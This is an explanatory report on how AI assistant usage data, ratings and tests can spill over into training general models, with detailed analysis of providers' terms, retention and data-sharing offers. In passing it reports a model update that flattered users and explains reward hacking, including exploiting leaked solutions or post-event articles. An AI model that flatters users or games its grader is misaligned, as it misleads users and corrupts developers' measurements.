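# Usage data and evaluations from AI assistants as training material for general models

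## How can use of an AI assistant become training data for a general model?

An AI assistant for forecasting, research or decisions is usually software written for that purpose and built on a general model, a language model sold for many uses. The provider is the company that trains the general model and sells access to it, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. The product maker is the company or nonprofit that builds the assistant, and it pays for each request it sends to the model through an API (a programming interface). People who use the assistant generate usage logs (stored records of what they asked, what the model answered and what happened next), ratings and corrections. The product maker also creates tests to check the assistant's quality. Spillover is the use of any of this material to train a general model.

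The possibility matters most to people who favor assistants over autonomous agents, meaning systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision. Someone who builds a forecasting tool to improve human judgment may want to know whether it also improves the agents. Assistants and agents are hard to separate because they often run on the same weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 reports a single model's scores on professional knowledge work, coding, operating a computer and coordinating several agents at once. If a forecasting product's data improves such a model, agents that use the model will run on the improved version too.

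### How a general model is made

Training starts with pretraining. The developer feeds the model a very large body of text, cut into tokens (words or pieces of words), and adjusts the weights so that the model gets better at predicting the next token. Commercial providers publish few figures about this, but Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) documented every stage of a fully open model in *Olmo 3*. They pretrained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, then ran a "midtraining" stage on 100 billion tokens chosen to strengthen math, code and question answering, then a stage on long documents. For the larger of their two models, these stages took about 47 days on a cluster of 1,024 processors, and everything after them took about nine days.

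Chat logs can contribute little to pretraining because there are not enough of them. The largest public collection comes from WildChat, a project that gave anonymous users free access to ChatGPT in exchange for permission to publish their transcripts with identifying details removed. The subset that *A paradox of AI fluency* (2026) draws on, which leaves out toxic exchanges, holds 3,199,860 conversations. If each averaged 2,000 tokens, the subset would amount to about 0.1% of the pretraining data that Ettinger and colleagues used. A big provider has far more conversations, but they are more likely to be used in later training stages, where a small amount of well-chosen data has a large effect.

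Pretraining produces a base model. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) explains that a base model continues the text of an instruction instead of following it. Developers correct this with supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model on examples of requests paired with good responses. A product can supply these pairs from real requests and the answers that users accepted.

Then comes reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model makes attempts, each attempt gets a score, and training makes the higher-scoring behavior more likely. The score can come from a reward model, a second network that predicts how good people would find an answer. To build one, developers collect comparisons in which a person picks the better of two answers. In the usual formulation the reward model gives each answer a number, *r*, and the probability that people prefer answer A to answer B is

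P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)).

A reward model score 2 points higher for A than for B corresponds to people choosing A about 88% of the time. Training fits the scores to the recorded choices. A shortcut called direct preference optimization skips the reward model and trains the language model directly on the comparisons.

The score can also come from a program that checks the answer, such as a unit test for code. In *What Broke & Why*, a practitioner's book on these methods, Verma (2026) says that fine-tuning teaches form, preference tuning teaches taste, and RL against a program teaches judgment. "Judgment" here means giving answers that a program can verify as correct, which is much narrower than what an analyst means by the word.

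### One request, three parties

Suppose a user asks a forecasting assistant how likely it is that a central bank will cut interest rates before March, and she attaches a memo from her firm. The question and the memo go to the product maker's server, which keeps a copy under her account so that she can come back to it. The software adds instructions and some recent news articles and sends everything to the provider. Many product makers also record each request in a separate logging and testing service. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* names several, including Braintrust, LangSmith and Langfuse. The company behind that service then also has a copy of the memo, unless the product maker runs the service on its own machines, which is possible with Langfuse.

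At the provider the request can leave several further traces. OpenAI lists them in its documentation for API customers:

| Where the copy sits | What it holds | How long by default |
|---|---|---|
| Abuse-monitoring log | Prompts, answers, results of automated safety checks | Up to 30 days, longer in some legal or safety cases |
| Stored response | The answer and the data needed to continue from it | At least 30 days |
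| Saved conversation | The running exchange | Until the customer deletes it |
| Prompt cache | Encrypted intermediate results of processing the prompt | Up to 24 hours |
| Uploaded files and test sets | Whatever the customer uploaded | Until the customer deletes them |
| Outside tools that the model calls | Whatever the model sent them | The tool owner's own policy |

The rows that apply to a request depend on which features the product maker uses. Some customers have zero data retention, a contract term under which the provider does not store their requests and answers, although OpenAI warns that certain features store data even then.

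Even when OpenAI keeps a copy of API data, it has not trained on that data by default since March 2023; the product maker has to opt in. If the user had put her question to ChatGPT itself, OpenAI would have been both the provider and the product maker, and the default would have been the opposite. OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* explains that the company trains on individuals' conversations unless they opt out, and that it may also use attached images and files.

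Suppose the assistant replies "35%" and the user lowers it to 25% before passing it to her boss. The product maker logs the edit and, in March, whether the bank cut rates. Its record now contains the question, the evidence available at the time, the model's answer, an expert's correction and the outcome. The provider saw only the first three. So the product maker often holds the most useful record for training, and that record reaches a general model only if the product maker shares it or trains a model itself.

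### From stored copy to training data

The most direct way is to train the model to imitate logged conversations, and there is good evidence that this has happened. Canada's federal privacy commissioner and three provincial counterparts investigated the models behind the early ChatGPT and found that OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 partly on a subset of users' conversations (Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada, *Overview of the Joint Investigation of OpenAI OpCo, LLC*, 2026). More than 99% of the pretraining data came from public web pages. The regulators relied heavily on OpenAI's written submissions and interviews with its staff, so these findings rest on the company's own account, given under investigation. That is stronger evidence than a help page but weaker than an audit of the data.

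Developers can use chat logs to train a model to play either side of a conversation. *Flipping the Dialogue* (2025) reports fine-tuning small open models on 343,951 WildChat conversations to play the *user*, which is useful for anyone who needs a simulated person to practice against. The larger model took 227 hours to train on four graphics cards. Raw logs can also contain a lot of automated traffic. *A paradox of AI fluency* estimates that more than 200,000 WildChat transcripts came from what looks like one person running an automated agent through the free service. A model trained on all the transcripts would learn to imitate that agent to a considerable degree.

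User feedback can be used to score an assistant's answers. Explicit feedback is a rating the user gives deliberately, such as a thumbs-up. Implicit feedback is a judgment the developer infers from behavior, such as the user's edit from 35% to 25%, or a question rephrased because the first answer missed the point. Either kind can sort logs into good and bad examples, train a reward model, or serve as a reward itself. *WildReward* (2026) trains reward models on ordinary interactions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that an April 2025 update to GPT-4o added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data from ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users and endorsed their doubts and impulses, and OpenAI began to withdraw it within three days. OpenAI thinks the new signal helped weaken the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. But the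 update also changed how the model used memory and fresh data, so people outside the company can't tell how much the new signal contributed to the problem.

The last way usage can become training data is through tests. Anthropic advises product makers to turn the failures that users report into test cases, and some do. *Evals for subjective, stateful agents* (Zhu and Arasanipalai, 2026) describes a test system at the video-editing company Descript. The system is built from real user projects, which the company can replay in under six hours whenever the model changes. A product maker can opt in to sharing its test sets with the provider. OpenAI's *Sharing feedback, evaluation and fine-tuning data, and API inputs and outputs* lists future evaluation and future training among the purposes of sharing.

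Rivals can take a shorter way and train on a model's outputs. Verma does this in a chapter on turning Claude's recorded work into training data. However, Anthropic forbids using Claude to develop competing models, according to a passage Willison (2026) quotes in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*.

### Why a test can also train

A test for an AI system needs a task with a way to tell success from failure, a setting in which to attempt it, and a grader, which is the program, model or person that scores the attempt. For open-ended answers, the grader usually works from a rubric, a written list of criteria. Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people in the business for the research organization Epoch AI, describe RL in nearly the same terms. The setting is called an RL environment and consists of the tools and files the model can use. In RL, the developer uses the score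 to update the model's weights instead of reporting it as a test result.

A forecasting question shows how small the step is. Let the environment be a search tool over an archive of news that stops on a certain date, and let the grader compute the squared error between the forecast and the outcome, counting 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. The model makes four attempts and answers 20%, 50%, 70% and 90%. The event happens. The errors are 0.64, 0.25, 0.09 and 0.01, with an average of about 0.25. A tester writes down the average and moves on. A trainer compares each attempt with that average and adjusts the weights to make the reasoning behind the 70% and the 90% more likely. (One question on its own would merely teach boldness. Squared error is a proper scoring rule, whose expected value is best when the forecaster states a true belief, and that property only helps over many questions.)

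A developer can also use the same materials for supervised fine-tuning, by keeping the successful attempts and training on them as examples. One employee of a company that sells environments told Barber and Denain that requests for RL outnumber requests for benchmarking by perhaps ten or twenty to one.

Some good tests make poor training tasks. RL of this kind depends on differences between attempts, so a model learns nothing from a task it always fails or always passes. Barber and Denain's interviewees wanted a success rate of at least 2 or 3%, and one suggested dropping a task once the rate reaches about 70%. Tasks that a model nearly always passes are still useful to testers, because a sudden failure shows that something has broken.

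Training also requires a more reliable grader than testing does. Anthropic reports that its Opus 4.5 model first scored 42% on a benchmark called CORE-Bench, partly because the grader rejected "96.12" where it expected "96.124991…". After staff fixed this and other faults and loosened the setup, the score rose to 95%. In a test, that mistake produces a misleadingly low score and takes staff time to fix. In training, the same grader would have pushed the model away from correct answers. A grader that gives credit when it shouldn't invites reward hacking, where a model scores well by exploiting a flaw in the grader without doing what its designers wanted. A coding model may find the finished solution in a later version of the repository, and a forecasting model could do much the same if its archive contains even one article from after the event.

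Once a test's questions are in the training data, which is known as contamination, a high score may reflect memory, so the test is no longer a reliable measure. Developers therefore keep a held-out set of questions that they never train on. Ettinger and colleagues point to an odder result from earlier work by others, in which RL with spurious rewards could work as well as RL with true ones if the model's midtraining data had already included the test.

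Even a held-out test influences the model somewhat. Anthropic recommends tests partly because they give researchers metrics to optimize against. A team that tries ten training recipes and keeps the one with the best score has let the test shape the model without training on any of its questions. This influence is not spillover, and a product maker has it even when sharing only its scores with a provider.

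### Permitted, possible, stated, measured

Claims about spillover rest on four different kinds of evidence, and arguments go wrong when people use one kind in place of another.

Some uses of data are *permitted by the terms*. For example, OpenAI's opt-in for test sets allows a product maker to share its tests and OpenAI to train on them. The opt-in doesn't show whether any particular test has been used to train a particular model.

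Others are *technically possible*, meaning that someone has made the method work, as with the small models trained on WildChat. A use can be permitted but not yet shown to work, or technically possible but not permitted. For example, a provider could fine-tune on its API customers' requests using well-known methods, but its own terms forbid it.

A use may also be *stated by the company*, and European law now forces some of these statements. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, providers must disclose whether they trained a model on data from users' interactions with their products. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 answers yes, and names feedback buttons and the chats and coding sessions of users who allow it. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) answers no for interactions with the model itself and yes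 for OpenAI's other products, adding that the company "may use" individuals' interactions with ChatGPT and its coding agent Codex. OpenAI also reports hiring experienced professionals to create data that represents real knowledge work. Neither company says how much user data it used, or at what stage of training. *GPAI Training Transparency*, a review of 80 such summaries by the Dublin research group AIAL, grades OpenAI's C+ for transparency and D+ for usefulness, and Anthropic's C and D+. The group found no summary for 46 other models that it thinks need one.

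An effect counts as *measured* when someone has compared two models that differ only in the data being tested and reported the difference. Ettinger and colleagues scored the model after each training stage, so they could report separate gains from fine-tuning, preference tuning and RL. A provider could make the same comparison by training models with and without its users' conversations. Outsiders can do this only with public logs, such as WildChat, and models whose weights they can train.

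## What do the terms of service allow?

Whether a provider may train on a conversation depends mostly on the kind of account it came from. Anthropic's defaults now match OpenAI's. Both companies may train on conversations from personal accounts unless the user opts out, and on data from business accounts or the API only if the customer opts in.

Four contracts set these rules. Individuals agree to OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026) or Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025). Businesses and developers agree to OpenAI's Services Agreement or Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*. Help pages and privacy policies supply the remaining details, and some of the most important exceptions appear only there.

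| Account | Training by default | How long the provider keeps data | Main exceptions | Date of the terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, personal (ChatGPT, Codex) | Yes, unless the user opts out | Until the user deletes it, then up to 30 days | Conversations the user rates, even after opting out | Terms of January 2026, privacy policy of May 2026 |
| OpenAI, business and API | No, unless the customer opts in | API: 30 days in abuse logs, longer for some features | Data and feedback the customer shares | Contract of May 2025, API data rules as of November 2026 |
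| Anthropic, personal (Claude Free, Pro, Max) | Yes, unless the user opts out | Five years with training on, 30 days with it off | Conversations the user rates or Anthropic flags for safety review | October 2025 |
| Anthropic, business and API | No, unless the customer opts in | API: up to 30 days, with exceptions | Data and feedback the customer shares | As of November 2026 |

OpenAI's default for the API used to be looser. *OpenAI Clarifies its Data Privacy Practices for API Users* (McKay, 2023) notes that data customers sent before March 1, 2023 could have gone into training. OpenAI has also replaced its May 2025 business contract with a version that took effect on January 1, 2026, according to ConductAtlas (2026), a service that tracks changes to such documents. The company's later statements keep the stricter default.

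### Personal and business accounts

OpenAI (2026) applies its business default to the API and to ChatGPT Business, Enterprise, Healthcare, Edu and Teachers. Anthropic's default covers Claude for Work, the government and education versions of Claude, and the API, including when customers reach it through Amazon's or Google's cloud. According to its *Service Specific Terms*, Anthropic normally can't see customers' prompts on those two clouds.

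Users can easily end up under the consumer terms without noticing. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, falls under them when a programmer signs in with a Pro account, and under the commercial terms when she uses an API key. A company that buys Claude Pro for its staff also gets the consumer terms. OpenAI's *US privacy policy* (2026) includes data from connected services in a user's "content", so an analyst who links a work drive to a personal ChatGPT account may make her firm's files available for training.

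Opting out also has limits. At OpenAI, it applies only to new conversations. Codex has a separate setting for training on the full environments in which it works, and the ordinary ChatGPT setting doesn't change it. The Codex setting matters because an environment provides most of what a developer needs to build an RL task, far more than a chat transcript does.

OpenAI removes a deleted conversation within 30 days, unless the user allowed training and OpenAI has already de-identified the data and separated it from their account. Someone who wants to avoid this can use Temporary Chat, which OpenAI excludes from training and deletes within 30 days unless it needs to keep the chat for safety or legal reasons.

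### Anthropic's change of August 2025

Until 2025, Anthropic made a stronger promise to individual users than OpenAI did. It agreed in its consumer terms not to train on their private material, except for feedback and content under safety review.

Anthropic's *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025) announced that the company would start training on chats and coding sessions from Free, Pro and Max accounts if users allowed it, and would keep those users' data for five years instead of 30 days. The changes did not cover anything under its commercial terms. Existing users originally had until September 28 to decide, but Anthropic later extended the deadline to October 8. After that, they had to choose a setting to continue using Claude. New users choose when they sign up.

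The change covered new chats, and old ones only once their owners resumed them. If a user deletes a conversation, Anthropic won't use it in future training, but this doesn't affect models already trained on it. Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* gives 30 days for removing a deleted conversation from the company's storage.

heise online's *Opt-out required* (2025) reports that Anthropic justifies the five-year retention period by the long time models take to develop. A model released in 2025 had been in development for 18 to 24 months, and Anthropic expects data collected consistently over long periods to make its models' behavior more stable. These reasons account fairly well for two years, but it's less clear why the company needs five, unless it means to use the same conversations for several generations of models.

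Anthropic presented the new arrangement as giving users a choice, while Open Terms Archive, a project that records changes to online contracts, classed it as a switch to opt-out consent (Wheeler (2025), in *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage*). Wheeler's label fits better. Existing users were asked, but the notice had a large "Accept" button with a small training switch below it, already set to "On", according to a press report reposted as aggregoctt's *Anthropic will start training its AI models on chat transcripts* (2025). Anyone who clicked through without reading it had agreed, and the contract allows training "unless you opt out".

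In the announcement, Anthropic was unusually direct about the data's purpose, which matters for spillover. It told users that their data would help future Claude models get better at coding, analysis and reasoning. Autonomous agents use these general skills as much as chat assistants do. The data also includes Claude Code sessions, which are records of an agent's work.

Anthropic has revised its privacy policy twice since then without changing the default. Anthropic's *Updates to our Privacy Policy* (2026) lists a January 2026 revision that mainly added a link to a policy on health data. The July 2026 revision describes the data Claude exchanges with connected apps during long tasks and the data Anthropic collects to check a user's age or identity. An earlier revision, from May 2025, is more relevant to product makers because it added a reference to the Development Partner Program, through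 which business customers can let Anthropic train on their data.

### Ratings and safety flags

When a user rates an answer, Anthropic stores the related conversation with the rating and uses it for training, even if the user has opted out. OpenAI has a similar rule that lets it train on the entire conversation.

Suppose an analyst has opted out of training. She uploads a confidential memo, asks for a forecast, and clicks thumbs-down because the number looks too high. The provider may now train on the whole conversation, including the memo, even though she meant to comment only on the number. At Anthropic, the five-year retention period also applies to the memo. She could easily have missed the rule at OpenAI, which has published two nearly identical versions of its page on how it uses data. The help-center version includes the warning about ratings, but the one on the main site, updated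 in March 2026, omits it.

The business contracts also have vague feedback clauses. OpenAI may use a customer's feedback without restriction, and Anthropic may use it without obligation to the customer. Neither contract explains what happens when a customer attaches a transcript to a complaint. The transcript is both customer content, which the provider may not train on, and part of the feedback, which the provider may use. OpenAI settles one case by treating feedback in its Playground, a web page where developers try out prompts, as opting in to training. Developers who test prompts there on real user data can avoid opting in this way by not using the rating buttons.

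If a forecasting tool has its own thumbs-up button, these clauses don't apply to it, because the click goes to the product maker.

Anthropic's other exception covers conversations that it flags for safety review. In its earlier terms, Anthropic gave the example of training models for its own trust and safety team. The current terms more broadly allow "model training" on flagged material to detect harmful content, enforce policies or advance safety research, without limiting which models can be trained. That would seem to include teaching a future version of Claude to refuse a certain kind of request. The sentence that forbids training on business customers' content has no exception for flagged material.

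Safety review affects how long providers keep business data. OpenAI can withdraw zero data retention from a particular customer for particular models, with advance written notice, if it needs to investigate or prevent severe risks. Anthropic went further for a while, starting on June 9, 2026, by keeping all prompts and answers from its most capable models for 30 days, whichever platform the customer used (Anthropic, 2026). It also made zero data retention unavailable in any workspace with access to these models, even if nobody there used them.

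Willing (2026) reports in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* that Anthropic began to withdraw its data retention requirement in September, after large customers objected. A new monitoring system is supposed to eventually restore the protections of zero data retention. OpenAI had announced a comparable system in August. The clause allowing the retention was still in Anthropic's terms in November 2026. It permits storage and safety reviews and doesn't mention training, so the general ban on training still applies to the stored data.

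### What a promise not to train leaves open

Under their business terms, OpenAI may not use customer content "to develop or improve the Services" without explicit agreement, and Anthropic "may not train models" on it. OpenAI's restriction covers more, because a company can improve a model with data that it never trains on. Yet Terms.Law's *Anthropic vs OpenAI vs Gemini*, one author's reading of the published terms, rates Anthropic's position on training as the most protective of the three.

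A provider might evaluate a candidate model internally by running last month's API requests through it and checking whether its answers are better than the current model's. OpenAI's wording appears to rule this out, because comparing candidates is part of developing a model. Anthropic's ban on training doesn't cover it, since evaluation isn't training. But Anthropic's confidentiality terms probably rule it out, because they treat customer content as confidential and allow Anthropic to use confidential information only to exercise its rights and meet its obligations under the contract.

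The terms are less clear about classifiers, models that sort text into categories such as harmful and harmless, which providers use to catch abuse. Anthropic's contract bans training "models" on customer content, and a classifier is a model. Yet when the company introduced its 30-day retention rule, it promised only that it wouldn't use the data for new Claude models or for any purpose unrelated to safety, according to a passage quoted in a forum thread (lebovic, in *Anthropic requires 30 day data retention for Fable and Mythos*). That would leave room for a safety classifier. OpenAI's contract allows it to use customer content to prevent abuse but forbids using it to improve the services. Training a better abuse classifier on that content arguably does both, and the contract doesn't establish which rule takes precedence.

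The terms also leave room for OpenAI to use statistics about business customers' usage when deciding what to train on. According to OpenAI's enterprise privacy page, as quoted by ConductAtlas, OpenAI may run business data through automated classifiers, partly to understand how customers use its services, and it treats the resulting labels as metadata. The ban on using "customer content" to improve services doesn't cover these labels, because the contract defines customer content as inputs and outputs. OpenAI could therefore count how many API requests ask for forecasts, see the number growing fast, and commission forecasting tasks for its next model. Customers' usage would then shape the model even though OpenAI hadn't trained on their questions. The wording isn't evidence that OpenAI has done this.

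The policy for personal accounts has a similar gap. OpenAI uses de-identified, aggregated personal data to improve its services and do research. Users can opt out of training on their content, but the policy does not specify whether opting out also stops OpenAI from using de-identified data to improve its services in other ways.

### Using a model's answers to build a rival

Providers also restrict how customers may use a model's outputs, even though the customer owns them under both business contracts. OpenAI forbids using outputs to develop AI models that compete with its products and services, with two exceptions. A customer may build models that classify or organize data, if it keeps them in-house, and may fine-tune OpenAI's own models through OpenAI's service.

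Anthropic's ban is wider, because it covers competing products and services as well as models. It can't extend to every product whose uses overlap with Claude's, since the same contract allows customers to build products on Claude. But the contract includes no test for which overlapping products are banned, and a literal reading could affect many customers, because Claude can do research, write code and make forecasts. xAI, the developer of Grok, has used similarly broad wording.

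If the 35% forecast in the earlier interest-rate record came from an OpenAI model, the bans still allow the product maker to fine-tune an OpenAI model through OpenAI's service on the whole record, including the expert's 25% and the outcome. The product maker may also build an in-house classifier that sorts questions by difficulty. Training its own forecasting model on the 35% answers is riskier, because OpenAI could argue that such a model competes with its products.

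The product maker could delete the model's answer and train on the question, the expert's 25% forecast and the outcome, none of which is an output. However, the expert reached 25% by adjusting the model's figure, and the contract doesn't address human judgments that build on an output. A cautious lawyer might want forecasts that people made before they saw the model's answer.

The terms let more data spill over to the model's provider than to rival laboratories. If the product maker opts in to sharing, the provider can receive the complete record, but a rival that wants to buy the same record for training can safely get only the parts that the model didn't write. Anthropic may suspend a customer that breaks the rule, and OpenAI's contract lifts its usual protection against claims for lost profits when a customer breaches these restrictions.

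### Who may train on work done in a product?

Someone who uses a product built on the API usually has a contract with the product maker but not with the provider. The provider treats the product maker as its customer and the user's questions as part of that customer's content, so the product maker decides whether to opt in to training. At Anthropic, it opts in through a single setting, Development Partner Mode, which lets Anthropic train on whatever data the product maker submits. Both providers leave it to the product maker to get the rights and permissions needed to submit its users' inputs, and require it to confirm that it has them.

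A user who wants to know whether data from a research assistant is used to train a general model therefore has to read the assistant's own terms. The provider promises not to train on the data by default, but the product maker can waive that promise. The provider contracts also don't stop the product maker from training on its users' work, apart from the limits on competing models.

If an assistant is also available as an app inside ChatGPT, OpenAI's developer terms say that the user's own agreement with OpenAI covers whatever passes between the app and the conversation. If the user has a personal account with training switched on, OpenAI may train on the app's answers along with the rest of the chat. A product maker that kept its data out of training by using the API could lose that protection by launching an app.

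| How the user works | May the provider train on it? | May the product maker train on it? |
|---|---|---|
| Personal ChatGPT or Claude account | Yes, unless the user opts out | Same company as the provider |
| Product built on the API | No | Depends on its own terms, within the ban on competing models |
| Product built on the API, with sharing switched on | Yes, on what the product maker shares | Depends on its own terms, within the ban on competing models |
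| App inside a personal ChatGPT account | Yes, unless the user opts out | Depends on the app's terms |

The forecasting platform Metaculus runs tournaments in which participants give their own probabilities for future events and win prizes for accuracy. Under its competition rules, Metaculus receives certain rights in everything a participant submits and may pass those rights to a sponsor or another partner (Metaculus, 2025). It has no obligation to keep entries confidential and may change the rules without notice.

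The rules do not mention AI training, and the site's general terms of use set the extent of Metaculus's rights in the forecasts and written reasoning. If an AI company sponsored a tournament, Metaculus could transfer those rights to the company. Whether the company could then train on the material would depend on how broad the rights were.

Metaculus also allows human participants to use AI tools, as long as the final forecast reflects their own decision. A participant who reasons through a forecast in a personal ChatGPT account and then enters it on Metaculus leaves two records under separate terms. OpenAI may train on the conversation unless she has opted out, regardless of what she has agreed to with Metaculus. The conversation is likely to be the fuller record, with her searches, discarded arguments and earlier estimates.

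## What do AI developers give in return for shared data?

A provider that wants to train on business customers' data has to ask for it, and some providers offer something in return. OpenAI gives certain API customers up to 11 million free tokens a day. Google offers limited free use of its Gemini models and may use the resulting data to develop its own products. Anthropic used to offer a discount but no longer advertises one. OpenAI also rewarded customers for sharing tests and fine-tuning data. Sharing tests this way was the most direct way for a purpose-built test to reach a provider, but OpenAI has been closing the products that both offers relied on.

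### OpenAI's free tokens

When the program began in December 2024, OpenAI offered 1 million free tokens a day across GPT-4o, o1 and o1-preview, and 10 million across three smaller models. It planned to end the offer in February 2025, then extended it to April 30. OpenAI's *Good News! Extended*, a 2025 post on its developer forum, replaced the end date with a promise of 30 days' notice. OpenAI sorts customers into five usage tiers, mainly by how much they have spent, and those in the two lowest tiers get a quarter of each allowance.

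The allowances were the same in September 2026. By then OpenAI had added GPT-5.6 Sol to the larger group and GPT-5.6 Terra and Luna to the smaller one. The list had 30 models, none from the newer GPT-6 family. OpenAI has already shut down many of the 30, and only nine will still work after January 14, 2027 if it keeps to its announced dates. In November a customer asked on OpenAI's forum which models would be free after December 11, when GPT-5 and o3 shut down.

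The owner of an API account can switch sharing on for the whole organization or only for selected projects. Enterprise customers and those with zero data retention can't share their traffic. Only some of the other customers see the offer of free tokens on their settings page, and OpenAI doesn't explain how it chooses them. One forum user in the second-highest tier complained that friends who used the API more, and others who used it much less, had the offer.

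Both input and output tokens count toward the limit, which resets at midnight UTC. If a request would take the day's total over the limit, OpenAI charges for the whole request. The customer also needs a positive account balance, and the free tokens don't cover tool use or fine-tuned models.

A customer can easily share far more tokens than it gets free, because sharing applies to everything a project sends. A project that sends 5 million tokens a day to GPT-5.6 Sol shares all 5 million with OpenAI and gets at most 1 million free. If the customer moves that project to a model that isn't eligible for free tokens, it keeps sharing and pays full price. According to the forum thread *Are GPT 5.6 Sol, Terra and Luna enrolled for complimentary daily tokens?*, the API's response lists OpenAI as the payer when a request is free. Customers can use this to check their bills, but not to identify every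 shared request, because paid requests are shared too.

### What a small nonprofit would gain

This estimate of the full allowance's price assumes that four-fifths of a nonprofit's tokens are input, which is plausible for an assistant that reads a lot of news before it answers. GPT-5.6 Sol's promotional price was due to end on November 30, 2026, so the calculation uses the regular price of $5 per million input tokens and $30 per million output tokens, as given in Axios' *Finding your goldilocks GPT-5.6 model* (2026). OpenAI's list prices per million input and output tokens are $2 and $12 for Terra, and $0.20 and $1.20 for Luna.

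| Models used for the full allowance | Value per day, upper tiers | Value per year, upper tiers | Value per year, lower tiers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million tokens on Sol, 10 million on Terra | $50 | $18,250 | About $4,560 |
| 1 million tokens on Sol, 10 million on Luna | $14 | $5,110 | About $1,280 |

(The lower tiers get a quarter of the tokens shown.)

Few small organizations would use 11 million tokens every day of the year. Suppose instead that the nonprofit makes 20 forecasts on each of 250 working days, and that each forecast uses 32,000 input tokens and 8,000 output tokens. A forecast costs 40 cents on Sol, so the year's 5,000 forecasts would cost $2,000, but they would all be free in the upper tiers.

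A new customer would probably start in the lower tiers, where the Sol allowance covers about six forecasts a day. The nonprofit would save $600 a year and still share all 5,000 forecasts, a saving of 12 cents per forecast shared. It could also get the forecasts beyond the Sol allowance for free by sending them to Terra, if the weaker model is good enough.

Even $2,000 overstates the benefit, because prices have fallen. OpenAI has listed the newer GPT-6 Sol at $2 and $10, so the same 5,000 forecasts would cost about $720. A nonprofit that values its privacy can therefore refuse the offer at a fairly low cost.

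In exchange for the free tokens, OpenAI gets the product maker's instructions to the model, the articles the software found, any memo the user attached and the model's answer. Besides training on them, it may use them to study usage patterns and measure quality. OpenAI has also plainly stated that spillover is one purpose of sharing. In a sign-up form for sharing API data that mentions no payment, it told customers that the data also helps improve its models' "general capabilities and safety".

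OpenAI still wouldn't see the analyst's correction or the outcome unless the product maker's software included them in another request, for example to show the model its past mistakes.

### The offers for tests and fine-tuning data

A test on OpenAI's Evals platform combined test data, prompts and criteria for scoring the answers. For a forecasting product, it could include several hundred resolved questions, their outcomes and a scoring rule, which is most of what reinforcement learning tasks need.

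OpenAI ran up to seven shared evaluations a week for free. The offer was due to expire at the end of 2024, according to the forum thread *OpenAI Evaluation is not free*, in which a customer complained of having to pay anyway. OpenAI extended the offer, and its help page still advertised it in September 2026, although the company had already decided to close the evaluation platform. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, the closure was announced on June 3, existing evaluations became read-only on October 31, and the dashboard and API were due to shut down on November 30. The free runs have therefore lapsed.

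The other offer was for reinforcement fine-tuning, in which OpenAI trains a private version of a model using tasks and a grader that the customer supplies. Customers who shared this data paid less to use the resulting model, but OpenAI's help page doesn't say how much less. According to OpenAI's *Model optimization*, o4-mini was the only model open to this kind of training, and OpenAI scheduled the fine-tuned versions to shut down on October 23, 2026. The discount therefore no longer applies to any model.

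OpenAI is also ending its other self-service fine-tuning. It stopped accepting new customers in May 2026, and remaining customers can start new training jobs only until January 6, 2027. The contract allows a product maker to fine-tune an OpenAI model on its forecasting records, but it can now do so through this service only if it was already an active user.

OpenAI closed these products to everyone, including customers who had never shared anything, so the closures aren't good evidence that the company has lost interest in customers' tests. Customers who opted in earlier gave OpenAI permission to use their tests in future training. They can switch sharing off, but OpenAI doesn't promise on its help page to delete what it already has.

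OpenAI (2026) recommends that former Evals users move to Promptfoo, an open-source program they can run on their own machines. Promptfoo doesn't send OpenAI the whole test at once, but OpenAI may still receive much of it through individual requests. If the test calls an OpenAI model from a project with sharing on, OpenAI receives the questions and the model's answers. If an OpenAI model also grades the answers, the grading request will usually contain the rubric and perhaps the correct answer. A product maker that wants free tokens without giving away its test can run the test from a separate project with sharing off.

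### Anthropic, Google and xAI

Anthropic's *About the Development Partner Program* limits sharing to Claude Code sessions that run through the company's own API. This limit excludes conversations from a forecasting assistant built on Claude. But Anthropic's contract covers whatever the customer submits, so a cautious product maker might want the narrower limit in writing.

Even under the narrower description, Anthropic could receive the questions and answers used to test a forecasting product. If a programmer asks Claude Code to fix the test software and it opens the file containing them, the file's contents become part of the session. These sessions are also more directly useful for training agents than most forecasting chats would be.

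In mid-2025, Anthropic offered a 30% discount to organizations in its data-sharing program. The discount was set to end on July 31, 2025, or earlier for any organization that left. The program's current description mentions no payment, only the chance to help improve Claude. Anthropic tells every member of an organization that the organization has joined, and keeps shared data for up to two years even if the organization leaves.

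People can share data with Google just by using its free services. The *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* allow Google to use prompts and answers from unpaid services to develop its products, including those for businesses, and its machine-learning technologies. Human reviewers may read and annotate the material. Unpaid services include the API's free quota and Google AI Studio, a web page for trying out the models. A developer who tests a research assistant on the free quota before launch may therefore give Google the assistant's instructions and test questions, even if the finished product runs on a paid account.

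xAI made the simplest offer. A mirrored copy of its documentation, *Free Credits Program*, describes $150 a month in API credits for teams that shared their requests, after they had spent at least $5. A team that had opted in could never opt out. Over a year the credits came to $1,800, close to the $2,000 that the nonprofit's forecasts would cost on GPT-5.6 Sol. The offer may well be over: *Grok (xAI) Free Tier Guide*, an unofficial list of free AI services, gives May 2025 as its end. That is weak evidence, and the mirrored page has no date.

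### Who accepts, and what the data looks like

Free tokens matter most to people with small bills. An allowance worth $50 a day could cover everything a solo developer spends, but it would save a company that spends $50,000 a day only 0.1%. The company could share one small project and keep the rest private, but its lawyers may not think the saving is worth their time. In the forum thread *Anyone getting underbilled for 3.6 terra?*, a solo developer thought OpenAI had made a billing mistake, then realized that about $20 of usage had been almost free because of the sharing program.

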